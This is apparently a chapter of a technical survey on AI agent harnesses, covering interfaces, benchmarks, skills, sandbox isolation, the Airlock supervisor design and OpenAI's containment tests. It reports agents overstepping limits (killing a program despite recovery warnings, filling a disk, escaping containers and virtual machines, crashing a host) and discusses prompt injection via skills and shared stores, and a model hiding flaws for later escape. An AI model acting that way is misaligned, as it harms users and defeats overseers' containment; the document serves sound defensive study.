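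*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time period. This lets the harness recreate the key without storing it. But a retry that falls into the next period would get a new key and could cause a second payment, and two intended payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one period could be treated as one. Storing a separate key for each intended payment avoids both problems.

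None of this works if the harness can't recognise a payment inside a command such as `python pay.py`, or if the script doesn't pass the key on. A dedicated payment tool outside the sandbox makes this easier because it can require a key for every payment.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle such failures in 25,930 runs with nine models. The runs used simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks, and Li deliberately dropped replies or delayed requests. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the stronger models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the service's records before trying again. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

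Better reasoning can't fully solve the second case. An agent must resend a request that never arrived to finish the task. Suppose it always does so within ten minutes if the records show nothing. If the original request is only delayed and goes through after eleven minutes, the agent will have received the same information and resent it, so the action happens twice. Waiting longer helps only when the maximum delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once to 99%. When delays ranged up to two hours, the share was only 84% with an hour's wait.

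Request keys worked much better. When Li made every service accept them for actions that were unsafe to repeat, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents usually used the keys without further prompting. In the delayed-request tests, none of the 432 retries with the original key created a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

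When software below the model automatically resent failed requests without keys, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the resend happened before the model could check anything. Anthropic avoids this mistake by reporting a dead sandbox to the model. The choice of harness made little difference in Li's tests, which compared three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and Codex CLI) with a minimal one, but Li restricted all four to the same tools, which removed some of their differences.

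The services were simulated, so these rates won't carry over exactly to real payments. Li also told the agents to perform each action exactly once, and removing that instruction made duplicates more common. Users may not notice duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the main test runs that produced one. Someone has to compare the payment service's records with the log to find a double payment.

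## Acting through a shell, files and a screen

Agents act through shells, file editors, database queries, browsers and graphical screens. These interfaces differ in speed, cost and the mistakes that agents make with them. They also differ in how much a checker (a program or person that reviews actions before they happen) can learn from the action itself. For example, the text of a shell command may reveal little about what the command does, so the harness can miss a payment made by `python pay.py`.

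### Shell commands, file edits and database queries

A shell takes a command as a line of text and returns the command's output and an exit code that indicates whether it succeeded. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a typical shell tool. It runs commands in a lasting session, so if one command changes the current folder, the next one starts in the new folder. If a command is still running after ten seconds, the model can keep waiting or interrupt it.

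Most shell errors are easy to notice. If the agent misspells a program's name or lacks a package, it gets an error message and can try again. Silent errors are more dangerous. An agent that has lost track of its current folder can run `rm -r old`, delete the wrong `old` folder and get no output, just as it would after deleting the right one.

A file editor does less, which makes it safer. Cheng and colleagues used one that can show a file with line numbers, create a file, insert text at a given line or replace one passage with another. It won't create a file where one already exists, and it replaces a passage only if the model quotes the old text exactly. If the model misquotes the text, it gets an error and the file stays unchanged, but the editor can't check whether the new text is correct.

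For tables of data, Xu and colleagues advise developers to use SQLite, a database that fits in a single file, and to tell the model what each column means. The model can then fetch the rows it needs without reading the whole table. To find the products whose sales fell, the agent might send this query:

```sql
SELECT product,
       SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q3' THEN amount ELSE -amount END) AS change
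FROM sales
WHERE quarter IN ('Q2', 'Q3')
GROUP BY product
HAVING change < 0;
```

The database returns one line for each product whose sales fell, however many sales are on record. A misspelled column name produces an error, but a query that compares the wrong quarters or counts refunds as sales runs normally and returns a plausible list. Read-only mode prevents a bad query from changing the data, but the list can still be wrong.

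### Browsers and screens

A graphical screen lets an agent use programs that have no command line. AWS's *Use computer use tools to automate GUI tasks with Amazon Bedrock models* describes a cycle in which the model requests an action, such as a click, and then receives a new screenshot. This works only if the model can locate things in an image. Willison noted in October 2024 that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't give coordinates on a screenshot, but the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could.

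Anthropic's *Computer use tool* now offers 17 actions, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `zoom`. The model can send several in a single reply. In one of Anthropic's examples, it clicks at the point [640, 60], types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot.

Some harnesses also give the model the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen that exists mainly for screen-reading software. An entry might read `button "Send"`, followed by its position, so the model can pick the button by name without estimating where it is. The tree's quality depends on the application that fills it in, and some applications leave out controls they draw themselves.

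A browser agent can work from screenshots, the accessibility tree or the page's underlying code. Many of its errors come from the website. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes sites that blocked automated visitors, required a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) or loaded content late. One site had removed the export function that a test task needed.

On a screen, a click can land in the wrong place or arrive at the wrong time. Models have become much better at aiming. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Timing is harder because the screen can change while the model generates its next action. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes a travel website with a moving pop-up.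 Agents found the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time they clicked.

Sending actions in batches reduces the number of times the agent waits for the model. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions per task in 103 rounds when it could batch them, and 190 actions in 190 rounds when it couldn't. It also completed slightly more tasks with batching, 20.6% against 18.5%. But the model can't see the result of one action in a batch before sending the next. If a click misses a search box, for example, the search text is typed wherever the cursor is.

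### How the interfaces compare

| Interface | Speed and cost | Error that is easy to miss | What a checker can learn from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Fast; one command can process thousands of files | Acting on the wrong file or folder | The command's text, but not always what a script will do |
| File editor | Fast; one change per call | Correctly placed but wrong text | The exact file and change |
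| Database query | Fast; returns only the rows requested | A valid query for the wrong question | Which tables it uses, and whether it reads or writes |
| Browser, using page structure | Depends on how quickly pages load | Acting on a page that has not finished loading | The page's address and the element's label |
| Screen | Slow; the model has to interpret images | A click on something that has moved | A position, which means little without the screenshot |

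The models tested on *OSWorld 2.0* used these interfaces in different proportions. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen. GPT-5.5 generated about 37,000 tokens per task and cost about $25, while Opus 4.7 generated 150,000 and cost $34. The two earned almost the same partial credit, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. The models differ in too many other ways for these results to isolate the effect of the interface.

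A purchase-order task shows how each approach can fail. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's internal code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval that had arrived in a chat message.

Combining the interfaces probably works better than using the screen alone. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for an earlier benchmark, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% when it used only the screen. An agent from the company Pointer used the same model but could also run code, and it scored 81.5%, though other features of Pointer's software may have contributed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also combines the interfaces on *OSWorld 2.0*, with one component performing screen actions and another running shell commands in the same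 virtual machine.

Giving an agent a shell, file access and a screen together makes it harder to supervise. A click at [640, 60] could press "Send" or "Cancel", so a checker needs the screenshot from that moment or the accessibility tree to tell which. Even then, the label could be misleading, because a website's developer could put "Next" on a button that submits a payment. An agent that also has a shell can bypass the buttons. For example, it can overwrite a document by editing the file directly, without triggering the program's confirmation prompt.

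XLANG Lab examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its document-recovery warnings to get past an unexpected prompt. Another noticed that only 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

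Newer models appear to be more careful. On OpenAI's internal test of computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. A safeguard that covers only one interface is still weak if the agent can act through others.

### Scores on screen-operating benchmarks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for measuring these abilities. It has 369 tasks in real applications, such as editing a document or changing a browser setting. A configuration file prepares the machine for each task, the agent attempts the task, and a script checks the resulting files and settings. In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%.

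In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version that addressed more than 300 reported problems. Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, and some scripts had rejected valid solutions. By August 2026, according to Yutori's copy of the results, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% using only the screen, and an agent from Intelligence Indeed that could also run code had scored 90.2%. Both figures come from single runs. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, also lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. These scores are well above the human result, but that result predates the repairs.

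Since most OSWorld-Verified tasks are short, XLANG Lab built *OSWorld 2.0* around work that takes a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its 108 tasks include an expense claim that requires the agent to follow a guide, match receipts to bank charges, find employee details in an old report and react to an email that arrives partway through. Scripts, with some help from a model acting as judge, check an average of about 27 conditions per task.

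The benchmark has a partial score, which gives credit for each condition met, and a strict score, which counts only tasks where the agent meets every condition. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the strict score. If an expense claim has 27 equally weighted conditions and the agent meets 26, it earns 96% partial credit and nothing on the strict score. The strict score is the relevant one for someone who wants to submit the claim without checking it.

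| Benchmark version | System | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 79.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 81.5% |
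| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 87.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% |

The 2.1 results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, and the Fable 5.1 scores come from Steel.dev. Part of the large rise since June reflects changes to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0. Scores also depend on the harness. R&D World notes that Anthropic's OSWorld figures changed after the company fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the model's output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

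The models tested in June usually failed because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. The strict score for Fable 5.1 suggests that models have since improved at finishing long tasks, but the grading was modified, so the results can't be compared directly.

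Screen work also remains slow. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost per task varies widely. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 in June, while the company Simular later reported a 73.0% partial score at $15.70.

### Staging inputs and collecting outputs

When a user supplies a 300-page report, the harness can paste its text into the model's context or put the file in the sandbox and tell the model where to find it. Xu and colleagues recommend the second method, known as staging. The model can then list the files, search for a relevant passage and read only that part. Pasting the whole report makes each call more expensive and the material harder for the model to navigate.

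Cheng and colleagues' template prompt uses two folders, `/testbed/input` for the user's files and `/testbed/output` for everything the agent produces. In their experiments, the agent wrote its final answer to `/testbed/answer.txt`, and the harness collected that file after the run. Scripts, failed attempts and notes stayed in the sandbox. A fixed location also lets the harness detect a missing answer, though the agent can still save an outdated draft there.

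Cheng and colleagues tested staging by asking models questions about sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, with the documents either in the prompt or in files. The models had a sandbox in both cases. The average score across seven models was 35.6% with the documents in the prompt and 49.6% with the documents in files. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 11.9% to 61.8%, while MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen models did slightly worse with files.

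That average probably overstates the benefit. Claude scored 60.5% with the documents in its prompt and no sandbox, so it could read them. The experiment limited each of these runs to 131,072 tokens, and documents in the prompt used up most of that before the agent ran a command. Staging avoided this problem, but a larger limit might have too.

### Agent skills

An agent that makes the same quarterly report every three months would normally have to work out the procedure each time. A skill stores the procedure in a folder of instructions and supporting files. For example:

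```
quarterly-report/
    SKILL.md           name, description and instructions
    build_report.py    script that calculates totals and draws charts
    template.xlsx      the company's spreadsheet layout
```

In OpenAI's hosted system, developers upload a skill as a numbered version. According to Xu and colleagues, the Responses API fetches the skill's name and description, copies the folder into the container and unpacks it. It then adds the name, description and folder location to the model's context. If the skill seems relevant, the model opens `SKILL.md` with an ordinary shell command, follows the instructions and runs the scripts.

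Loading the details only when the model needs them lets a developer install many skills without filling the context window. It also makes the description important, because a model given only "helps with reports" may never open the right folder. A skill can go out of date, for instance if the company renames a column that the script uses.

Skills from strangers carry a larger risk. The model treats the text in `SKILL.md` as guidance, and the scripts run with whatever access the agent has, so a malicious skill can contain both a prompt injection and the program to carry it out. Developers can reduce the risk by reviewing each version of a skill before they use it.

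### Does a sandbox help with tasks other than coding?

Cheng and colleagues used their minimal set of tools to measure how much a computer helps a model with work that isn't mainly programming. Seven models answered questions in six areas, first with text alone and then with a sandbox. The sandbox had internet access, Python with some scientific software, and three tools: the shell, the file editor and a command for ending the task. The agents could install anything else they needed and had up to 100 turns. The scores below are percentages, with the text-only score to the left of each arrow and the sandbox score to the right.

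| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics | Long documents | Biomedicine | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 37.0 → 38.0 | 59.3 → 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 55.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 | 60.3 → 74.7 |
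| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 26.2 → 28.2 | 73.0 → 61.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 40.4 → 35.4 | 65.0 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 34.7 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 9.4 | 33.7 → 29.0 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. The gains are easiest to explain in tasks where a program can calculate or check an answer. In one task, the agent had to write three sentences about medieval history with equal numbers of characters and no words in common. Its first attempts were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and shared the word "the", so it wrote a program that combined sentence parts and found 363 valid sets. In a chemistry task, an agent installed software that converts compound names into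 molecular structures.

Only Claude and DeepSeek improved in all six domains, although Cheng and colleagues' summary says that strong models had "consistent performance gains across all evaluated domains". GPT-5 and Kimi did worse in biomedicine, and MiniMax's score for following instructions fell by almost 12 points. Some gains were tiny, such as GPT-5's improvement in chemistry, which amounted to about two questions out of 450.

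Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did worse in four areas when given a computer. It took almost twice as many turns as the other models on average but rarely used them to search files, calculate or fetch information. Giving a weak model a computer can therefore make it slower and less accurate.

The experiment can't separate the value of running code from the value of internet access, because the text-only models had neither. Cheng and colleagues reworded questions so that agents couldn't simply look up the answers, and inspected a sample of runs by hand.

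The sandbox greatly reduced token use on long documents. Qwen3-Coder's use fell from about 103,000 tokens per question to 13,000, although its score also fell slightly. On the other five kinds of task, token use rose in 17 of 20 comparisons across four models. DeepSeek, for example, used 22,000 tokens per chemistry question, up from 3,600. Total use across all six kinds of task still fell by 16–51%, mainly because the long documents accounted for most of the tokens. A service that handles mostly short questions would probably use more tokens with a sandbox.

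Training fixed much of the small model's difficulty with the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues put reading material into files, sometimes alongside irrelevant documents, and rewarded the model for its final answers. This raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score with the sandbox from 32.5% to 53.3% and cut its average number of turns from 23.7 to 7.0. Training on the same kind of material without a sandbox raised the score only to 33.1%, so the gain seems to have come from practice with the sandbox. Sandbox training also raised the model's text-only mathematics score, from 46.0% to 51.0%. Qwen3-Coder, which already used the sandbox well, gained 12.2 points on long documents but lost 2.3 on following instructions.

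The models in this experiment date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. GPT-5 and DeepSeek already scored almost 98% in mathematics with the sandbox, so newer models have little room to improve on that test.

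## Isolating the agent's code from the host

An agent that can install software and write its own programs can run almost any code. Without a sandbox, that code has the same access as the person who started the agent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names prompt injection, for example through a downloaded code repository, as the main threat here. The sandbox therefore has to isolate the agent's code from the host even when that code is hostile.

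The host's kernel is the most important thing to protect. It is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs use system calls to get access to these. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the code that handles one can let a program take over the kernel and therefore the machine.

Engineers compare isolation mechanisms by their trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that an agent can't read other users' files, a container's trusted computing base includes the host's entire kernel. A smaller base has fewer bugs to find and less code to check. How much of the base the agent can reach also matters, since a large component that accepts only a few kinds of request may be safer than a small one that accepts any kind.

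### From process restrictions to confidential virtual machines

The lightest mechanisms restrict an ordinary process. With seccomp, a program gives the kernel a list of permitted system calls, and the kernel refuses the rest. Seccomp can't check which file a call refers to, so developers often combine it with Landlock, which limits access by folder. Programs that the process starts inherit both restrictions and can't remove them. The restrictions slow the process only slightly, but the agent can still use any permitted call to attack the kernel that enforces them.

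A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine. Linux namespaces hide other processes, file systems and networks, while control groups cap the processor time and memory the container can use, according to the technology news site The Stack. Most Linux software runs in a container unchanged and at nearly full speed. However, all the containers on a host share its kernel, so a successful attack on the kernel can expose the host and every other container.

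gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls, handles many of them itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker may therefore have to compromise gVisor first and then attack the host from there. Interception slows down programs that make many system calls, such as those that open thousands of small files, but has little effect on long calculations. Some software fails because gVisor doesn't reproduce every Linux feature.

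A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to keep each one separate. The agent can take over its own kernel and still be inside the virtual machine, but it can also attack the hypervisor and the simulated devices, such as the network card. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) points out that even a harmless-looking feature like a display gives an attacker more code to target.

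MicroVMs leave most of these devices out. Firecracker, built by Amazon Web Services, runs microVMs. Kata Containers lets ordinary container tools start each workload in its own small virtual machine, and can use Firecracker to do so. Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts Kata, reports two arguments for using it with agents: each agent has separate memory, and the system clears that memory after the run, so one agent can't leave anything there for the next. These protections don't cover files or notes that an agent saves outside the virtual machine.

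The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read and change the machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents this. AMD, Intel and Arm each have their own version. The technology protects the virtual machine from the host, whereas a sandbox is meant to protect the host, so running an agent inside a confidential virtual machine does not automatically make the agent harder to contain. Its main use in an agent system is to protect the supervisor, which checks the agent's requests, from a host that the agent may have taken over.

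| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What must be trusted | Cost in speed | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (seccomp, Landlock) | Kernel, and any files or network the rules don't block | The host's kernel and the rules | Very small | Programs fail if they need a blocked call or folder |
| Container | Kernel | The host's kernel and the container software | Small | Runs most Linux software |
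| gVisor | Kernel, through a limited set of calls | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Noticeable for programs with many system calls | Some Linux features are missing |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | Processor, hypervisor and a few simulated devices | The hypervisor, the device software and the processor | Extra memory and start-up work for a second kernel | Runs most Linux software, but may lack special hardware such as graphics cards |
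| Confidential virtual machine | Processor and scheduling, but not private memory | The processor and its firmware, plus the software inside any machine that enforces policy | Depends on how data enters and leaves | Needs a processor that supports it |

Agents have escaped from containers, ordinary virtual machines and microVMs in tests, according to Abdollahi and colleagues and DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). A test by Trail of Bits, a security company, still gives the ranking some support. It found that an agent running GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape the virtual machine its tester normally used but failed to escape from Firecracker. The agent crashed the host, and the tester thought it might have escaped with more time. The test covered one model on one person's computer, so it shows that Firecracker is harder to escape from, but not how much harder.

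Maintenance can matter as much as the choice of isolation mechanism. Trail of Bits concluded that hosts need a Linux distribution that delivers fixes quickly, because a capable agent can find and exploit flaws that developers have already fixed elsewhere. A neglected virtual machine could therefore be a weaker barrier than a well-maintained gVisor installation.

### How Airlock separates the agent from its supervisor

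Airlock is a research design that moves parts of OpenShell into a separate virtual machine. For this design, Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls the kernel of its own virtual machine, and that the host is also hostile and may be helping the agent.

Under these assumptions, the usual arrangement fails because it relies on host software to separate the agent from the supervisor. Putting both in one confidential virtual machine protects them from the host, but an agent that takes over the machine's kernel also controls the supervisor. Airlock therefore gives each its own confidential virtual machine. The workload machine holds the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker, and the Airlock machine holds the supervisor, the credentials and the policies.

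The workload machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has a file-system device and a socket device for exchanging messages with the Airlock machine, which serves both. If the agent's script tries to contact `sales.example.com`, the request goes through the socket device to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the request, as in OpenShell, and opens the connection from the Airlock machine's own network card. The request has to take this route even if the agent has taken over the workload machine's kernel.

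Airlock controls file access in a similar way. It keeps OpenShell's file limits, which an agent in control of its kernel could remove, and adds a second check in the Airlock machine that uses the same policy. This check covers every process in the workload machine, including the broker, and refuses requests from any user account that no rule mentions. When an administrator starts a sandbox, the sandbox's rules can only narrow the ones already in force.

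The two machines exchange data through a region of memory that the host can't read. When they start, each supplies a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial software and settings. Trusted firmware, the low-level software beneath the hypervisor, compares the policies with its own measurements. If they match, it connects the shared memory, removes any memory that the workload shares with the host and prevents later changes to the policies.

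The firmware can also produce a signed statement of these measurements. Someone elsewhere can check the statement to confirm what software the machine started with, which is called attestation. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a travel website that accepts a booking only from an agent confined by a known policy. The website would need to know the correct measurements in advance. Attestation wouldn't show whether the agent was honest, or whether an attacker had taken over the software since it started.

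Airlock's trusted computing base consists of the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine. The machine includes a full Linux kernel, so the base isn't small. The improvement is that the agent can reach the base only through the two devices and a few firmware calls. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code to existing software. Some of that code is in the workload machine, and containment doesn't depend on that part.

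### An audit log that survives a break-in

An agent that defeats its supervisor could normally erase the evidence. Airlock keeps a log of policies, file decisions, connections the agent requests, and traffic leaving the Airlock machine. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, so changing an old record breaks every later link. Hashing alone wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the machine, because they could recalculate the whole chain.

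Airlock therefore sends the records in small batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but doesn't change or delete old ones. Each entry contains a hash of the whole batch and up to 8 KiB of the records themselves. Any records beyond that limit exist only on Airlock's own disk. An attacker could delete those, but an investigator could still tell from the entry how many were missing. Airlock also sends a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so that an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

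New encrypted web connections must wait until the ledger confirms their record, because data can't be recalled once it has left. File operations don't wait, and by default Airlock sends their records every two seconds. If an attacker took over the Airlock machine, the ledger would already hold a record of every encrypted connection opened by then, but might lack the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. The attacker could then add false entries but couldn't rewrite those already in the ledger.

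The log combines all reads and writes to an open file into one record, and it stores each connection's destination but not what the agent sent. Because the agent waits for the ledger, it can't open new encrypted connections if Microsoft's service is unavailable, and in practice it would soon lose contact with its model.

### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board, because no commercial processor with the Arm features they needed was available. The board lacks those features too, so the team imitated them in software, and the timings are only estimates. They checked separately, in an emulator, that the design worked. The tests couldn't show whether real hardware would withstand an attack.

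| Measurement | Compared with | Comparison result | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to the other machine and back | Signals relayed by the host | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply | Both programs in one machine | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | Both programs in one machine | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Average task, without the audit log | OpenShell in one machine | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
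| Average task, with the audit log | OpenShell in one machine | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

Signalling is faster than with a simpler way of connecting two virtual machines, but agents don't necessarily run four times as fast. The connection slows large transfers the most. Socket throughput, the amount of data carried per second, was 51–70% lower than between two programs in one machine. The slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, still more than the 2.5 that the board's network card can handle.

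Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. The exception was a test that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing, as a database might. Its throughput fell by 35%, and the typical wait became 2.5 times as long.

The task times come from 12 benchmark tasks, which the agent attempted six times in each configuration. Nobody checked whether its answers were correct. Local work took 33% longer with Airlock, but whole tasks took only 7% longer because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The audit log added about 0.26 seconds to each new encrypted connection, and the agent opened about 15 per task. Disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps, so small differences between task times don't mean much.

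### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock doesn't protect against physical attacks or flaws in the processor and its firmware. A hostile host can stop or delay the agent because it still schedules both machines. It could also try to communicate with the agent through small differences in timing, which Airlock makes harder but doesn't rule out. Stored files need extra protection against a host that replaces the disk's contents with an older copy. Abdollahi and colleagues built an early version of this protection.

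Of these exclusions, the misuse of permitted services matters most for everyday use, and OpenShell can't prevent it either. If the sales manager's agent is allowed to send email and a prompt injection makes it send the figures to a competitor, Airlock would protect the email password and record the connection, but the competitor would still receive the figures. Better isolation can't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to escape the sandbox to send the email.

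### How OpenAI tests its containment

OpenAI now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the environments where it trains and evaluates them. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was investing in automated tests that would continuously simulate attacks. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a large exercise with the company's strongest models.

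According to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, teams of agents aimed to reach the live internet, cross OpenAI's internal security boundaries and communicate between environments that were supposed to be isolated. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Success at these goals is easy to judge. For example, if an invented secret placed in one environment turns up in another, the separation has failed.

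OpenAI told the agents to search for flaws and gave some of them source code and technical documents. Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "agents can't be locked up", adds that OpenAI supplied configurations and information about vulnerabilities. This makes the test more demanding than an attack by an agent that must discover everything itself. The results therefore don't measure how often an agent would try to escape, or succeed, during ordinary work.

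The exercise led OpenAI to patch software, tighten network restrictions and add monitoring. It also worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, to fix problems in their software. Other organisations that use these tools can install the fixes.

By August, OpenAI had already changed some of its rules to require stronger sandboxes for code written by models and for any software that a model's output could compromise. The second requirement would cover a harness that runs outside the agent's sandbox. OpenAI also began removing shared services and permanent access rights, and designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It has since built offline environments for training that would otherwise use the web.

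Testing of this kind can find flaws but can't show that none remain, and Huxiu notes that a stronger model may find new ones. A model testing its own containment could also hide a flaw to use in a later escape, so a report of no flaws from the agents is weaker evidence than a flaw they demonstrate.

### Is sandboxing enough?

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, states that the attack on Hugging Face showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Few people who write about agent security seem to disagree, but they differ over what to do about it.

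One response is to strengthen the isolation and use several layers. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident calls for controls that are robust and independent. If two layers fail independently and an agent has a one-in-ten chance of defeating each, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of defeating both. If both rely on the same host kernel, one bug might defeat them together, and the chance of defeating both could be close to one in ten. For this reason, running gVisor inside another container adds less protection than a second independent layer would.

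In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers nested layers with monitoring throughout, and expects the hard part to be processing millions of warning signs quickly enough to act on them. akingscote thinks a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on someone's own computer, but that tests of a model's hacking abilities need a whole system of defences. More layers mean more software to maintain, and a login or logging service that every sandbox can reach may become a target.

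Isolation also does not stop agents from influencing one another through the services they share. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes this problem in a passage that Willison quotes. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the other agents did. Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents could play the same role for personal agents, allowing a malicious instruction to spread from one to the next even if each agent stayed in its sandbox.

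This is a reason to assume that isolation will fail or that an agent will get around it, and to limit what the agent can do next. In Anthropic's terms, the approach reduces the possible damage from a failure instead of its likelihood. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends credentials that work only for the intended operation, explicit authorisation for actions that are destructive or affect outside systems, and write access that an operator can observe and revoke. Docker doesn't want a person to approve every action, because people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully. Docker sells sandboxing products, but these measures don't depend on them.

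Trail of Bits combines both responses by recommending Firecracker or something similar, along with minimal access, active monitoring, a time limit for each agent and a clean environment for each use. Airlock has a similar fallback, since an agent that reaches the network without going through the supervisor still has none of the user's credentials.

Limiting access works well when the agent's job is narrow. An agent that can only read one company's sales figures can't do much with a stolen connection to its sales service. Limiting access works less well against a model that can break into other systems, because the model can obtain new credentials after it escapes. It is also hard to limit the damage from an escape in a research cluster, where the agent may be able to reach other experiments, valuable models and the systems that monitor them.

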